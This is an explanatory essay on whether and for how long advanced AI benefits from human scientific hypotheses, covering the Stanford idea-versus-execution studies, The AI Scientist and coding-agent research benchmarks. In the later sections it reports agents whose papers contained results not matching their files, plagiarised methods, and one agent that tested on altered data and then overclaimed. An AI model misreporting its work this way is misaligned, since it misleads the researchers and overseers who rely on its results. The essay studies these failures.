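# How long advanced AI would still need human-generated scientific hypotheses

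## What it means for AI to need human hypotheses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose scientific hypotheses, design experiments, write the code for them and prove theorems. It is an open question whether they still benefit from hypotheses that people supply, and how long any benefit will last. A hypothesis is a proposed answer or explanation that an experiment, a dataset or a proof could support or refute. A research idea is broader and consists of a question and a proposed way to answer it. Ideation means producing hypotheses and research ideas, and execution means carrying an idea out, from the code to the write-up.

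Most of the systems build on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets them answer questions and write prose, code and proofs. An agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. It plans, searches or runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next.

How long AI will need human hypotheses affects what researchers should do with their time and what funders should pay for. *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, lists deciding which questions are worth answering among the jobs left to people. Its guess is that experimental scientists have "30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks" before machines take over their work too.

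How long AI needs human hypotheses also matters for safety. Some people argue that an AI that benefits from human ideas would have a reason, whatever its goals, to keep the people who have them alive and working. This argument assumes that advanced AI will keep needing people. Some plans for overseeing AI rely on a similar assumption, since people who supply the ideas can see where the research is heading. If the need lasts three years, neither the argument nor the plans can rely on it after that.

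### The stages of research

AI may need human help with some parts of research but not others. Research can be divided into six stages: choosing a question, proposing hypotheses, selecting among them, designing a test, running it and interpreting the result. Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever in the 1840s, which the philosopher Carl Hempel uses as his model case in *Scientific Inquiry*, included all six.

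Semmelweis worked in the First Maternity Division of the Vienna General Hospital and wanted to know why its mothers died of childbed fever at a higher rate than those in the Second Division next door. In 1844 the fever killed 260 of the First Division's 3,157 mothers, or 8.2 percent, compared with 2.3 percent in the Second Division. By 1846 the rates were 11.4 and 2.7 percent.

There were many hypotheses. The accepted explanations were vague atmospheric influences that spread over whole districts, or overcrowding. A commission blamed rough examinations by medical students. Another theory was that the cause was terror, because the priest had to walk through five wards of the First Division behind an attendant ringing a bell to reach a dying woman. Semmelweis also noticed that women in the First Division gave birth on their backs and women in the Second on their sides.

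Known facts ruled out several of these hypotheses. The Second Division was more crowded than the First, and an epidemic would almost certainly have reached the rest of Vienna. For the other hypotheses, Semmelweis worked out what he should observe if each were true. If terror of the priest was killing the women, deaths should have fallen when he started coming quietly by another route, but they did not. Changing the delivery position made no difference either.

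Then, early in 1847, a student's scalpel cut Semmelweis's colleague Kolletschka during an autopsy, and Kolletschka died with the symptoms of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that he and the students were carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands from the autopsy room to the wards. He ordered the students to wash in chlorinated lime before every examination. In 1848 the First Division's death rate was 1.27 percent, slightly below the Second Division's 1.33 percent.

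As Hempel explains, a failed prediction refutes a hypothesis if the prediction really follows from it, but a successful prediction only supports the hypothesis, because false hypotheses can also make true predictions. Semmelweis's hypothesis made a true prediction even though it was too narrow. He and his associates later examined a woman with a festering cervical cancer and then, without disinfecting their hands again, twelve other women, eleven of whom died. He widened the hypothesis because matter from living bodies could also cause the fever.

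Semmelweis's successful idea came from an accident he happened to know about. A machine that had read every medical book of 1846 would not have had that clue, however well it reasoned. Some of what people contribute to research may likewise be information that nobody has written down yet, and an AI working in the laboratory could pick it up as they do.

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) also divides research into six stages, from reading the literature to producing the finished paper, but it combines formulating the problem and finding the hypothesis under "idea generation". Under that scheme, an AI that thought to ask why the two divisions differed would be classed the same as one that thought of hand-washing after somebody else had asked.

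### What AI does in research in late 2026

In mathematics, people have mostly supplied the questions and AI has supplied the ideas for answering them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as settling special cases. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most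 famous open problem in mathematics (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

The record elsewhere is more mixed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's regular work, which includes planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in a later round, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers AI superhuman at particular parts of science, such as searching the literature and tracking the probabilities of very many hypotheses at once, but still ranks people higher at practical feel for experiments and at spotting questions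 that are important "rather than merely tractable".

People also still start most of the work. According to *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), the initial ideas for automated research systems come largely from human insight, task descriptions written in advance, or a person who picks the hypotheses. *Position* (2026), a review of AI agents in scientific teams, likewise finds that people set the question and judge the output in the systems it covers. This is weak evidence that AI needs people in those roles, because someone who builds a system to answer questions will naturally give it a question, whether or not it could have found a better one.

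### Three senses of "need"

"AI needs human hypotheses" can mean that AI cannot produce hypotheses without people (dependence), that human hypotheses are better than AI's (superiority), or that human hypotheses still add something to what AI produces (complementarity).

Taken literally, the claim that AI needs human hypotheses has been false for years. In the 2000s the robot scientist Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. AI still depends on people in a looser sense, because people gave Adam its field and background knowledge, and today's models learned from human writing. Even that dependence may weaken in mathematics, where, as The Transmitter points out, a computer can check a proof, so a model can learn from its own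 attempts without human examples. Experiments on animal behaviour will need human labour for years yet, but an AI could need that labour without needing anyone's hypotheses.

Evidence on superiority usually comes from blind review, in which judges score proposals without knowing who or what wrote them. Carrying out the ideas and scoring the results gives better evidence. Both methods measure whether human or AI ideas are better, and the results are easy to mistake for evidence about complementarity, which neither method measures. A lab deciding whether to keep asking people for hypotheses needs to know about complementarity, that is, whether human ideas add something useful to the AI's.

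### A test for complementarity

The test is a subtraction:

> net value = value of AI with human ideas − value of AI alone − cost of the human ideas

Complementarity holds when human hypotheses add more value than they cost, with both sides of the comparison given the same number of tests. Value means whatever the research is meant to achieve, such as solving problems or preventing deaths. The cost is best measured as what the same money and time would have achieved if spent on more AI.

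Suppose there are 100 problems and a budget of two tests for each. AI's first-choice hypothesis is right for 60 problems. Its second choice is right for 55, but the first choice already solves 50 of those, so testing both solves 65. A human hypothesis is right for only 30, fewer than either of AI's, but 15 of those are problems where AI's first choice fails. Testing AI's first choice and the human hypothesis therefore solves 75. If the money for the human hypotheses would otherwise have bought enough AI work to solve 4 problems elsewhere, their net value is 75 − 65 − 4 = 6 problems.

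This gain is lost if the AI ranks hypotheses by their individual chances and tests the top two, because it will test its own two every time and stop at 65. The assumption that AI's guesses overlap is realistic, since *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found AI-generated ideas more tightly clustered than human papers in the same area.

Human ideas can also be good but add nothing. Suppose tests cost so little that AI tries ten of its own hypotheses on each of the 100 problems and solves 80. The person now offers one hypothesis per problem and is right on 70, more often than any one of AI's ten. If AI already solved all 70 of those problems by trying more hypotheses, the total stays at 80 and the net value is 80 − 80 − 4 = −4.

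That conclusion depends on tests taking little time or money. When a test takes a year, a hypothesis that is right on the first attempt instead of the seventh saves a lot of time, and that saving should count toward the hypothesis's value. Researchers have begun to measure such savings with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. *TasteVal* (2026), for instance, rates a model's choice of experiments by the computing time the model needs to match human experts.

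Complementarity can end in two ways. AI may come to solve the problems that only human ideas used to reach, or the cost of human hypotheses may come to exceed the gain from them. If AI work becomes three times cheaper, the money in the first example buys 12 solved problems instead of 4, and the net value drops to −2. Human hypotheses would then still solve problems that AI misses, but the money would be better spent on AI work.

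### What experiments with people and AI have found

Most measurements of complementarity involve people and AI answering the same question, and don't involve research ideas. They also use a slightly different baseline, the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), where people and a language model managed stock, the team scored 0.5338, about 10 percent more than the 0.4842 scored by the better of the two alone, not counting the cost of the person's time.

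In medical diagnosis, people can improve AI's accuracy even when they are less accurate than the AI. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development compared doctors' diagnoses with those of five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models beat 85 percent of the human diagnosticians on average. Adding people still improved accuracy because they and the AI made different mistakes, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) similarly reports that adding more language models to a group mostly brought repetition, while adding people brought useful variety. However, the models in the diagnosis study were of the generation of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer ones may not leave the same gaps for people to fill.

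*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by roughly 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval for the effect, −0.39 to −0.07). Chance is unlikely to explain a loss that consistent with the data. On tasks that involved creating something, which are closer to generating ideas than tasks that involve choosing from a list, teams gained 0.19 on average. The interval for that estimate ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may be no true gain.

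Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended largely on which was more accurate to begin with. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, AI alone detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people alone with 55 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. With photographs of birds, AI alone was again 73 percent accurate, but people alone reached 81 percent and the two together reached 90 percent.

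A human-AI team outperforms the AI alone only if the people correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overriding its right answers. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) build a general theory around such corrections. In seven clinical case studies, they find what they call a "dominance trap", in which people may correct the AI less when it performs much better than they do, and the benefit of including them can disappear.

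These losses don't transfer directly to hypotheses. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and could overrule the AI even when it was right. Someone who gives an AI a hypothesis to test cannot overrule it. If the hypothesis is bad and the AI gives it no more weight than it deserves, the only loss is the resources spent coming up with it and testing it once.

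## The Stanford experiments: ideas rated, then carried out

Three researchers at Stanford University, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, ran the first large controlled comparison of human and AI research ideas. First, experts rated written proposals from people and from a language model, without knowing which were which. Then other researchers spent about 100 hours each carrying out a sample of the proposals, and experts rated the results. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now several generations old.

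### How the team collected the ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) limited the comparison to one topic in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The topic was prompting, or finding instructions that make a language model perform better. Prompting projects need little computing hardware, which suited the team's plan from the start to have people carry out the ideas.

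The researchers recruited people on Slack, on X and at a conference, and required each to have at least one paper at a major AI venue. Of the 104 participants, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, including 24 who did both. Most of the writers were PhD students. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as coding, factuality or social bias, and had ten days to propose one idea. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on it and were paid $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas that reviewers liked best.

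For each topic that a person chose, an AI agent also produced an idea. The agent searched an academic database for up to 120 papers, ranked them by relevance, and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt contained ten of the retrieved papers and the titles of the ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat them. The agent still repeated itself so often that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were left after the team removed those too similar in meaning to an earlier one.

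The agent ranked the survivors in a Swiss-system tournament. In each of five rounds, Claude compared pairs of proposals with similar scores and gave a point to the one it judged better. The team had tested Claude as a judge on pairs of real conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time. They still didn't fully trust the ranking, so Si also picked 49 of the agent's proposals by hand as a third set. Only 17 of them were also among the agent's top choices.

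Writing style could have revealed whether a proposal came from a person or the agent, so both used the same template, and a language model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

### The ratings of the proposals

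The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and scored each proposal from 1 to 10. These are the averages over all reviews:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The team analysed the scores in three ways, treating each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant (unlikely to come from chance alone) in all three analyses, and their lead in excitement was significant in two. They scored slightly lower than the human ideas on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

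The AI ideas that a person had selected received the highest overall score. This is the closest either study comes to testing complementarity, though Si only selected ideas and did not contribute a hypothesis. The test is also weak, because the team compared each set of AI ideas with the human ideas but did not compare the two AI sets directly.

The first stage may not have measured the best that people can do. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in only the top 43 percent of ideas they had worked on. In a later study, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), experts rated human and AI plans for eight projects, and the two scored about the same overall. The AI's margin shrank sharply as the human plan got better (a correlation of −0.95). Part of that correlation is arithmetic,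 since the margin is the AI score minus the human score, but it still suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on how hard the people tried.

The Stanford reviewers also disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the same ideas near the top and bottom. Agreement was 56.1 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9 percent at a large AI conference, where reviewers had seen actual results.

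Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so a proposal could score well by sounding exciting even if it was impractical. In their comments, reviewers complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation and relied on unsuitable datasets. They found the human ideas less innovative but better grounded. One reviewer wrote that a human idea wouldn't be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work".

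### What happened when people carried the ideas out

For the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 66 researchers to turn ideas from the first stage into finished projects. Participants named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning where it came from. Forty-three finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. One participant dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest did so for personal reasons.

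Participants had three months. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They submitted their code and a four-page paper, and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five for each project. The reviewers judged that projects based on AI and human ideas were about equally faithful to the original ideas and had equally good code, so careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to explain the results. However, participants spent more time on the human ideas, an average of 112.6 hours compared with 93.7 for the AI ideas.

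The ideation-execution gap is the change in an idea's ratings between the written proposal and the finished project. For the 43 ideas that people carried out, the average ratings were:

| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

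The human ideas kept their ratings on every measure except the overall score, while the AI ideas fell on all four measures and ended up rated below the human ones. Neither set scored well in absolute terms. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 4 means "Ok but not good enough" for a major AI conference, and 3 means a clear rejection. Still, some participants later turned their projects into paper submissions.

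### Why the fall is significant and the final difference isn't

After execution, human ideas scored 0.66 points higher than AI ideas on effectiveness. The human leads in effectiveness, excitement and overall score are statistically significant if all 181 reviews count as independent evidence. But the four or five reviewers of each project judged the same outcome, so their scores together provide little evidence about AI ideas in general. Counting each project once leaves 19 human and 24 AI projects, and none of the differences is then significant. The p-value for effectiveness is 0.27, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

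AI ideas led human ideas on effectiveness by 1.17 points before execution and trailed by 0.66 afterwards, so their scores fell 1.83 points more. That difference was large enough to detect with 43 projects (p = 0.003).

Another explanation, from Si and colleagues, is that comparing each idea with its own earlier score cancels out differences in quality between ideas. This would help if ideas that scored well as proposals also tended to score well as projects, but the correlation between the two effectiveness scores was only 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ones, so there was very little to cancel. The result must be significant mainly because the swing was so large.

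Some of the swing may be due to chance. Across all the ideas in the first study, AI led by only 0.38 points on expected effectiveness, or 0.47 in the set that Si picked. Among the ideas later carried out, it led by 1.17. That sample seems to have included AI ideas with unusually high ratings and human ideas with unusually low ones, and scores that are extreme by chance tend to move back towards the average when somebody rates the ideas again. If the AI ideas had started with the usual lead, they would have lost about one point more than the human ideas instead of nearly two.

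The second study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated Claude's proposals. It is weaker evidence that the human ideas were better, although the scores somewhat favored them. Like other head-to-head comparisons of human and AI ideas, it doesn't test whether the two complement each other.

If expert ratings of proposals correlate so weakly with how the projects turn out, then studies that compare only proposals, including later ones with far more reviewers, can't show whose ideas are better.

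### What reviewers noticed only after execution

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias would make a solid paper at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but added that they might well not. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results. The AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, did little better than simply prompting a model to be empathetic.

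Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed weaknesses that had been present in the proposals. They objected that a method had beaten only the simplest alternatives, used different measures from earlier work, or needed too much computing. Almost nobody reading the proposals had raised the computing demands or the missing comparisons.

Some AI proposals scored highly because they included experiments that were too expensive to run. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal said this could be a major contribution. To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer marked the project down for having no human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution in six of the 24 AI projects and in none of the human ones.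 This explains only a small part of the gap, since the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly further than those of human ideas when Si and colleagues left those six out. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

People who have run such projects know roughly what they can finish in three months and which comparisons a reviewer will ask for. This knowledge probably helped the human ideas keep their ratings. A model could learn it too by running experiments, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no chance to do that here.

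### Were the AI ideas new?

In the first study, the AI ideas beat the human ideas most clearly on novelty. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, suspected that reviewers had missed copying because they weren't expecting any. They gave 13 experts AI-written research documents, told them to presume plagiarism and asked them to find the source. Forty of the 50 documents came from the Stanford agent. Each expert chose the three documents out of five that were closest to their own field, often spent more than an hour on one, and scored its similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as plagiarism, meaning that the document borrowed significantly from existing work or that its method matched an existing one point for point.

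Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied whether they agreed. These researchers confirmed plagiarism in 24 percent of the documents. Including unconfirmed claims raises the share to 36 percent. The experts had flagged two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues printed as examples. Automated detectors, including the commercial service Turnitin, were poor at catching this kind of copying, which reuses a method but not its wording.

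The paper's peer reviewers objected mainly that experts who presume plagiarism are likely to find it, and that nobody can say whether 24 percent is high without a similar search through human papers. Gupta and Pruthi compared their instructions to asking programmers to look for bugs, since people find more when they are looking and others can check each find.

In place of a control group, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to find complaints of plagiarism in old peer reviews of human papers at four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The rates ran from 0.8 to 6.3 percent. This comparison isn't fair, because those reviewers weren't looking for plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi argue that such reviewers miss it. The rate for human papers could be a good deal higher under the same search.

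The sample also has a weakness, because the final figures include ten published examples that Gupta, one of the 13 experts, had examined during exploratory work. Gupta had flagged six of them. Some of the examples came from the AI Scientist, a system made by Sakana AI. Its developers replied that many of the missing citations were omissions of a kind that human authors also make.

Even so, 12 confirmed cases in 50 make the first study's novelty scores look too high. Reviewers were supposed to score originality, but they probably rewarded some ideas that came from other people's work they hadn't read. An old idea may still be worth trying on a new problem.

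### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the execution experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct evidence on whether the ideation-execution gap has closed. Several newer studies cover parts of the question.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from recent models with papers that people published in 2026. In blind review, the proposals trailed the papers by 11 points in overall rating. In ratings of execution, the gap was 8 points for proposals that matched a human idea and 15 for those that matched none. The blinding was weak, since reviewers flagged 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 percent of the human papers. Dislike of AI writing could therefore explain part of the gap. Nobody carried the proposals out, so their scores are predictions of the kind that failed in the Stanford study.

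In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tried to separate the quality of ideas from the quality of execution in finished economics papers. Li compared 41 human papers from two leading journals with 912 AI papers from a University of Zurich project in which language models choose a policy question, collect and analyse data, and write up the result. Li reduced the idea of each paper to a paragraph of 120 to 150 words and had two specially trained language models estimate the probability that it was exceptional. The human ideas averaged 47.1 percent and the AI ideas 16.5 percent. A third model graded execution out of 5, where the gap was much smaller, with 4.38 for the human papers and 3.84 for the AI papers. Li attributes 71 percent of the total difference in quality to the ideas.

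This looks like the reverse of the first Stanford result, where AI ideas scored higher than human ones before they were carried out. Much of the change comes from the human work used for comparison. Most of the Stanford writers thought of their ideas within ten days, whereas Li's human papers had been selected by top journals. Li's idea scorers had also been trained on publication records to treat journal prestige as the mark of a good idea, so papers from prestigious journals were bound to do well. Li's count of methods doesn't depend on those scorers. It found that 74 percent of the AI papers, but only 24 percent of the human papers, used difference-in-differences, a design that compares changes where a policy applied with changes where it didn't. The Zurich system looks for policy changes to study, which favours that design, so the AI papers' narrow range of methods may come from the system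 as much as from the models.

The closest follow-up is by the same Stanford group. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human executors with software that turns an idea into code, runs it and reports the score. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and showed each model how its earlier ideas had performed before it proposed new ones. After the first round, the model generated part of each batch by combining and varying the ideas that had beaten the starting code. The rest of the batch had to be different from what it had already tried.

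On one task, the search raised a small model's accuracy in mathematical reasoning from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. The best student in a Stanford graduate course had reached 68.8 percent on the same task with the same training time. The winning solution simplified the standard training method and tuned its settings precisely. On the other task, the search cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The human record on a public leaderboard was 2.1 minutes.

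Unlike the 2024 agent, these models could discard an idea when it failed, and on the mathematics task that was enough to slightly outperform the best student. On the speed task, the search left a lot of room for better ideas, and more rounds didn't reliably produce them. Opus 4.5 kept improving throughout the search, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Si and colleagues didn't start the models from human ideas, so the experiment can't show whether those would have helped the two that levelled off.

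## Systems that carry out a whole research project from their own idea

In the Stanford experiments, either people carried out the AI's ideas or, on two tasks with a fixed score to improve, software did. Other systems do the whole project, from thinking of an idea to writing the paper. The best known is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with university researchers.

### How The AI Scientist works

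Sakana AI gave the first version of The AI Scientist a code template, a short working program that trains a small model, and the system looked for ideas it could test by changing that program. The later version, introduced in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), writes its own starting code and needs only a broad theme.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe both versions in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The template version keeps an archive of ideas and adds to it in batches, mostly by varying or extending existing ones. For each idea, it writes a hypothesis and an experiment plan, and scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches an academic database for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. Gupta and Pruthi found that automated tools often miss a borrowed method in new wording, so passing this check is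 weak evidence of originality. The template-free version starts by writing something like a paper's abstract, with a problem, a new method and the expected result, and revises it after searching the literature.

To test an idea, the template version plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. The template-free version uses a tree search, which tries several variants of an experiment in parallel and branches out from the promising ones. The system either tries to repair a program that crashed or has a language model pick a working variant to develop further, based on its results and the quality of its plots. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing or changing components to see which ones matter.

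In one run, the idea was to stop an image classifier from relying on shortcuts, such as colour, by making it learn more slowly the features it picks up quickly. The first program tested this on coloured handwritten digits. Later programs fixed a crash, balanced the colours across the digits and added photographs of faces and birds. These changes improved the test a lot but didn't change the idea. More searching of this kind can't do much for a project that starts from a poor idea.

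The system then writes the paper from its notes and plots, and an Automated Reviewer scores it. This reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with real ones from ICLR, a leading AI conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66 percent for papers from 2025. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier experiment at another conference. However, the Automated Reviewer was much more lenient. It accepted 52 percent of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human reviewers in the earlier experiment accepted 17 percent of rejected papers.

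The Automated Reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system used newer models or more computing time per paper. Even a lenient reviewer can detect this trend, but better code or clearer writing would also raise the scores, so the trend doesn't show that the ideas improved.

### The paper that passed peer review

Lu and colleagues also submitted papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. Workshops are smaller events held alongside a conference, with lower standards for acceptance. The team gave the template-free version the workshop's theme and let it generate ideas, experiments and papers. At each stage, they picked the most promising outputs, until they had three manuscripts to submit. They checked that each idea fitted the theme, that its code ran and implemented it, and that the formatting was correct, but they did not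 edit the papers.

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it because it had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-generated submission.

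The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, or about two in three, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. It accepted one of the AI Scientist's three papers, which is too small a sample to show whether the system does better or worse than the usual author. The accepted paper reported a negative result, so the workshop's focus on interesting negative results probably helped it. Lu and colleagues reviewed all three papers themselves and concluded that none met the standard of the main conference.

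Lu and colleagues argue that without human filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair argument that the system can produce a passable paper, but it isn't evidence of how often it does. Selecting ideas is also part of research, and people did some of the selecting here. The team lists "naive or underdeveloped ideas" first among the system's common failures.

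A newer system, described in *AutoResearch* (2026), used its own idea to raise a score for cross-modal retrieval from 32.84 to 34.69. Cross-modal retrieval means searching one kind of data with another, such as finding a picture from a description. The experiment didn't test whether a human idea would have raised the score more.

### 117 papers from general-purpose agents

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary coding agents could do research without an elaborate system around them. The three agents were Claude Code, which ran on Opus 4.6, Codex, which ran on GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code, which ran on K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 broad computer science topics, such as computer vision or operating system design, which produced 117 papers.

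The agents had to find their own ideas, and people gave them only short guidelines on how to do it. They were to read the newest papers first, look for gaps, check that nobody had already done the work, and state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. The guidelines also included warnings about weaknesses that Si and colleagues had found in AI ideas, including vague implementation and missing comparisons.

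An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its estimate of 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR 2025. But this reviewer barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review all the papers with access to the code and logs. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the papers and files, and judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue.

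Most of the problems they found were in execution. About half of the papers had experiments too limited to support much of a conclusion, such as a single small dataset or one run of a process that involves chance. In 24 percent, the agent hadn't followed its own plan. Some agents also made things up. The results or settings in the paper didn't match the files in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's. With more powerful hardware, Codex's average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

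The study provides much less evidence about the quality of the ideas. The human inspectors chose not to assess novelty because they considered it subjective, whereas anyone can check a reported number against a file. Only AI reviewers rated novelty. It's also unclear whether human hypotheses would have helped these agents, since an agent that invents its results wouldn't properly test a person's hypothesis either.

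Still, the agents' choice of project affected how well they could carry it out. Kimi Code proposed a new method in 79 percent of its papers and planned an average of 13.2 experiments per attempt, more than it could complete. Codex planned an average of 5.7 and mostly wrote empirical studies, often presented as pilots. That kept its papers honest, but many studies were too small to establish much.

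### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but not yet made public. The agents had to come up with their own hypotheses without seeing the papers, and one or more of each paper's original authors graded the result. The main advantage of this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, is that the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training.

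One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, so that it goes off when a change in the data makes the predictions worse but not when the change is harmless. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and separate funds for computing.

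The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. Both papers had worse problems than a lack of originality. The personality paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark on any criterion, and the alarm paper got 2. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to the authors' own early approaches.

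The problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test of the first of three candidates gave some positive results. It never returned to the other two. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using data it had altered, and then argued that the kind of alarm it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

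Neither agent recovered. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, and they finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. David Africa, an author of the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

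A person could have helped by suggesting a hypothesis if the agents had run out of good ones. But an agent that drops good hypotheses after poor tests would probably drop a person's too. Poor testing seems the more likely problem in the early hours of both runs, since the agents began with much the same ideas as the experts, though those weren't necessarily the ideas that eventually worked for the experts. A human idea might have helped more later in the runs, when the agents needed a new approach, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't try adding one.

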